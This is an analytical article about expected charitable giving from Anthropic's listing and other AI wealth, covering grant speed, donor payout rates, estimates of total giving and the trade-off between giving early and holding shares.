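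Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In its best example, Coefficient approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant is to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

Twelve days is very fast for $10 million, but it covers only the time to approval, not payment. Coefficient Giving chose the example, which is unusual because few applicants have a Fields Medal, and has published no average. Coefficient says staff time remains the main limit on its work, so someone with an ordinary proposal may still wait months. It also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important ones.

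Larger grants also save staff time. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026, including the $160 million for Resolution.

### What advisers tell outside donors

At the July event, Berger said that people with liquid money "should probably try to spend faster". They could fill urgent gaps before other donors arrive, and help build organisations able to use those donors' money. He didn't mention AI timelines in that answer. His advice didn't apply to most of Anthropic's staff, whose shares were not yet liquid.

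Reich, who is not a donor adviser, gave more specific advice. He told donors who use a donor-advised fund (DAF) to commit to paying out a generous percentage each year, perhaps 10% or 20%. If the investments don't grow, a donor who pays out 10% of the remaining balance each year will have granted 41% of the original money after five years, and one who pays out 20% will have granted 67%. But if the account holds stock that rises 10% a year, paying out 10% barely shrinks it. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2030 would need to pay out faster than either rate.

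Reich thinks short timelines should persuade Anthropic's donors to move quickly if they have "the courage of their convictions". He says wealth advisers encourage the opposite by marketing DAFs as a place to leave money until donors have a strategy. DAF sponsors earn fees on the money they hold, so they have a reason to keep it invested. Reich gives no figures for how common this pitch is. Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint in August, warning that "later" can mean 12 months, 12 years or never.

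The table sorts the public advice from organisations that advise donors or hope to.

| Adviser | Public advice on speed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, on Good Ventures' money | Spend faster | Short timelines, then the coming wave |
| Coefficient Giving, to other donors with liquid money | Spend faster | The coming wave |
| Counterfactual Capital | Find advice soon after a listing | Money may otherwise sit in DAFs |
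| Longview Philanthropy | No recommended rate | None |
| Founders Pledge | None apparent for donors with new AI wealth | None |
| Giving What We Can | None apparent for donors with new AI wealth | None |

No adviser in the table tells outside donors to hurry because AI timelines are short. Advisers may well do so in private. They have a good reason to prefer Berger's argument in public, since it can also persuade donors who think transformative AI is decades away or who mostly care about malaria or farm animals.

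### Kaufman's case for giving before Anthropic's donors

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio argued for giving before Anthropic's donors do. At the time, people were discussing a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, and a prediction market's median date for a listing was June 2027. Kaufman usually gives away 50%, but was considering drawing on savings to give more.

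Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. The donor could give all of it now or half each year.

| Plan | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year |
|---|---|---|
| Give $200,000 now | $1.2M | $10M |
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1M | $10.1M |

The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's income this year but only 1% next year. Kaufman had run a scientific programme and knew how long one takes to grow, so he thought the charity would get more out of the money now.

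One reader asked how quickly the value of extra money falls as a charity gets richer. If it falls in exact proportion to income, a dollar does about nine times as much good this year as next. That seems far too steep for most charities, since one with ten times the income can usually find a good use for another dollar. Kaufman answered that the argument depended more on smooth funding. A charity that grows from $1.2 million to $10 million has a slightly easier jump than one that starts at $1.1 million.

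Another reader thought the largest funders should already have dealt with the problem. If Coefficient sees a wave coming, it can move its own spending forward until a dollar does as much good in one year as in the next. Smaller donors would then gain nothing by hurrying. This is a good objection in theory, but Coefficient didn't have enough grantmakers to spend all the money it already had, so it couldn't have moved hundreds of millions of dollars forward by a year.

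Others doubted that the money would come. One expected "moderate-heavy disappointment" because people tend to become more selfish as they get rich, and because few people under 40 have given away millions soon after a windfall. Another put the chance of an AI bubble at 95%, and a third person replied that nobody should be that confident about bubbles.

The argument is also stronger for some causes than others. Anthropic's donors will probably give little to campaigns to halt AI, so supporters of those campaigns have less reason to rush. They will probably give much more to research into what happens inside AI models. A donor who cares about that research might do best to fund training now, so that there are enough researchers to hire when the money arrives.

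A year later, Kaufman looks about half right. Anthropic listed seven months before the market's median date, at five times the value Kaufman had in mind. But little of its employees' wealth seems to have reached charities yet. AI safety funders hoped to give 3.2 times as much in 2026 as they gave in 2025, with Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation accounting for about two-thirds of the hoped-for increase.

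A charity that received an early gift in December 2025 was therefore right to expect the field to have more money later, although Anthropic's staff weren't the main cause. The delay also means that people with cash in December 2026 still have a few months to give before most of Anthropic's employees can.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, tried to estimate the size of that wave by adding up three pools of money, using valuations from May.

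| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850B | About $220B |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900B | About $90B |
| Anthropic's employees and match | Scaled up cautiously from an earlier estimate | About $60B |
| Total | | About $370B |

If the donors spend 10% of this a year, they will give $37 billion. In a more optimistic case, where both companies double in value and donors spend 15%, they would give $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion. Americans already give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add about 6% to 17%.

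Later figures support the estimate of total assets. At Anthropic's listing price, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, and the employees' pledges and match were worth about $66 billion. Adding $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation gives $398 billion, which comes to about $40 billion a year at the same rate.

The 10% rate is much less well supported. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Those rates apply to money already in a charitable vehicle, and most of the founders' shares aren't in one. The philanthropy adviser Bridgespan (2026) reports that American households with at least $500 million give away 1.2% of their assets a year.

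We can redo the calculation with a different rate for each source:

- the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5% of $220 billion, or $11 billion
- the employees' DAFs pay out 20% of $60 billion, or $12 billion
- the founders give 1.2% of their whole stake of about $117 billion, or $1.4 billion.

The total is about $24 billion, a third less than Ransohoff's. Even this may be too high for the first few years. Reich said the OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is about 0.5% of its assets. If the foundation kept giving at that rate, the total would fall to about $14 billion.

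Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones. But he warned that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies and that the first years are especially hard to predict. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, is more doubtful and wouldn't "bet the farm" on the numbers, given the Giving Pledge's record. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement with earlier enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge, DAFs and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expects the new money to be less transformative than people think.

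AI safety is a small enough field that even the lower figures would matter. If 5% of the money went to AI safety, Ransohoff's $37 billion would provide $1.85 billion a year, as much as the field's funders hoped to give in 2026. The $14 billion estimate would provide $700 million, adding 38% to what they hoped to give. Either amount would make it harder to find good projects that nobody else had funded.

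One critic of Ransohoff thinks charities could easily absorb the money, since the US has more than 1.5 million of them and $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000. This is a fair point about food banks and homeless shelters, many of which could use a larger budget next month, but it applies much less to AI safety, where a funder often has to recruit a founder before there is anything to fund.

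### Giving in February or keeping the shares

Holders of Anthropic shares have had a strong financial reason to wait. Anthropic was worth $380 billion on 12 February 2026, according to GIC (2026), one of the two investors that led its funding round. It was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing in November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The company's value nearly quadrupled, but each share gained less because Anthropic issued new ones.

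Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, gives the February price as $259.14. The share counts imply that Anthropic later split each share into about ten, which makes the comparable price $25.91. Anthropic (2026) sold shares at $83 in its listing, so a donor who waited had 3.2 times as much to give (83 ÷ 25.91). Dividing February's valuation by June's share count gives a starting price of about $22, but that count includes stock that Anthropic issued after February.

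Employees who sold in February probably got roughly the same price as the new investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to value the company at $350 billion or more before the new investment. Adding the investors' $30 billion gives $380 billion.

Let *v* be the good done by a dollar granted in February divided by the good done by a dollar granted in November. Selling and giving in February was better if:

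*v* > 3.2

A few grants probably passed this test. Suppose a $100,000 grant in February would have kept a research team together, and hiring a similar team in November would cost $400,000. The February grant was better, because the shares that funded it would have sold for only $320,000 in November.

Short timelines alone could hardly justify selling. If *p* is the chance that a November grant comes too late to matter, and nothing else changes, then *v* = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). *v* exceeds 3.2 only if *p* is above 69%, and very few people thought in February that AI safety grants would probably be useless by November.

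Adding other donors makes the condition easier to meet. Let *w* be how many times more good a February dollar does because fewer people are competing to fund the best projects. Giving in February was better if:

*w* ÷ (1 − *p*) > 3.2

If there is a 20% chance that November is too late, *w* has to be above about 2.6. That is possible for a neglected project about to attract several rich donors, but unlikely for the field as a whole, because most of Anthropic's donors still couldn't give by November.

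This calculation uses a price that nobody knew in February. A donor who thought the shares were fairly priced might have expected them to rise by 10% in nine months. That donor would have needed a *v* of only 1.1, and a 10% chance of being too late would have been enough to justify giving. Many employees thought the shares were worth more than investors were paying, so they needed a higher *v*, and they turned out to be right about the price.

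The benefit of waiting to give also depends on when the shares do well. If Anthropic's price rises, thousands of other donors with the same stock get richer too, and the best projects become easier to fund. For example, if a $26 share has an equal chance of rising to $83 or falling to $13, its average future price is $48, a gain of 85%. But if a dollar does only half as much good when those other donors are richer, the $83 is worth $41.50 in today's terms. The average then falls to about $27, which removes nearly all the benefit of waiting.

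The match made personal sales even harder to justify, because an employee who sold shares and donated the cash gave up the company's contribution. Before tax, such a sale was justified only if *v* exceeded 6.4 with a one-to-one match or 12.8 with a three-to-one match. The basic threshold of 3.2 applied only to shares that were already in a DAF or above the matching limit.

The cap on DAF sales in the tender offer, and then the lockup, left most holders little choice. When the lockup ends, they should compare the growth they expect from then on with what they lose by waiting. The gain since February should not affect their decision.

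For example, suppose an employee expects the shares to rise by 20% over the next year. They also think there is a 10% chance that a grant made after a year will be too late, and that new donors will make each dollar 15% less useful. A dollar held for the year would then be worth:

1.20 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.92

The employee should give at once, despite expecting a very good return. If they expected the shares to rise by 40%, the result would be 1.07 and they should wait. Small differences in optimism about Anthropic can therefore matter as much as views on when transformative AI will arrive.

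### The risks of hurrying

In spring 2026, an Anthropic employee warned people in AI safety not to assume the company would go public. Many companies prepare to go public and never do, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic's finance team could know its plans. The employee thought the field should get ready for the money without counting on it. Anthropic did go public, but the advice is still sensible for a charity deciding how many people to hire, since no one knows how much Anthropic's employees will give to AI safety or when.

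Another commenter remembered people leaving their jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX's Future Fund was handing out money. After FTX collapsed, more people were competing for about the same funding as before. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out that the new wealth comes from companies with real revenue. That makes the wealth less likely to disappear suddenly, though share prices could still crash.

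Some charities have become more careful as a result. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Donors can make this easier by promising two or three years of support when they ask a group to grow. A donor whose wealth is all in one stock would need to sell enough shares to cover the promise.

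Quick decisions may also lead to worse grants. Coefficient's experience in 2025 is mildly reassuring. Its technical safety team tripled in size, its giving grew roughly as fast, and one of its grantmakers judged that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. But the grantmaker was judging the team's own work, before most of the results could be known. The team also increased its giving in 2025 by hiring more people, whereas in 2026 Coefficient has sped up partly by spending less time on each grant, which is riskier.

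Suppose 10% of grants fail after a three-month investigation, and 15% fail after a two-week check. The quick check loses about 6% of the expected value. It is still the better choice if the value of the money would fall by more than that over the extra two and a half months, a rate of about 24% a year. When grantmakers are scarce, the quick check also gives the same person time to investigate another project.

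These numbers are made up, and the gap in failure rates is probably much smaller for some grants than for others. An adviser who has followed a research group for five years can renew its funding in a week without overlooking much. A new organisation with an unknown leader needs more careful review, particularly if it could damage the field's reputation or make it harder for a better group to start.

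Donors can also wait too long to give. Anthropic's staff are busy, and one observer worried in 2025 that many would put off deciding where to give until AI had transformed the world. Another expected them to give most of their money early because so many think that change will come soon. Their giving after the lockup ends will be the first real test of these predictions.
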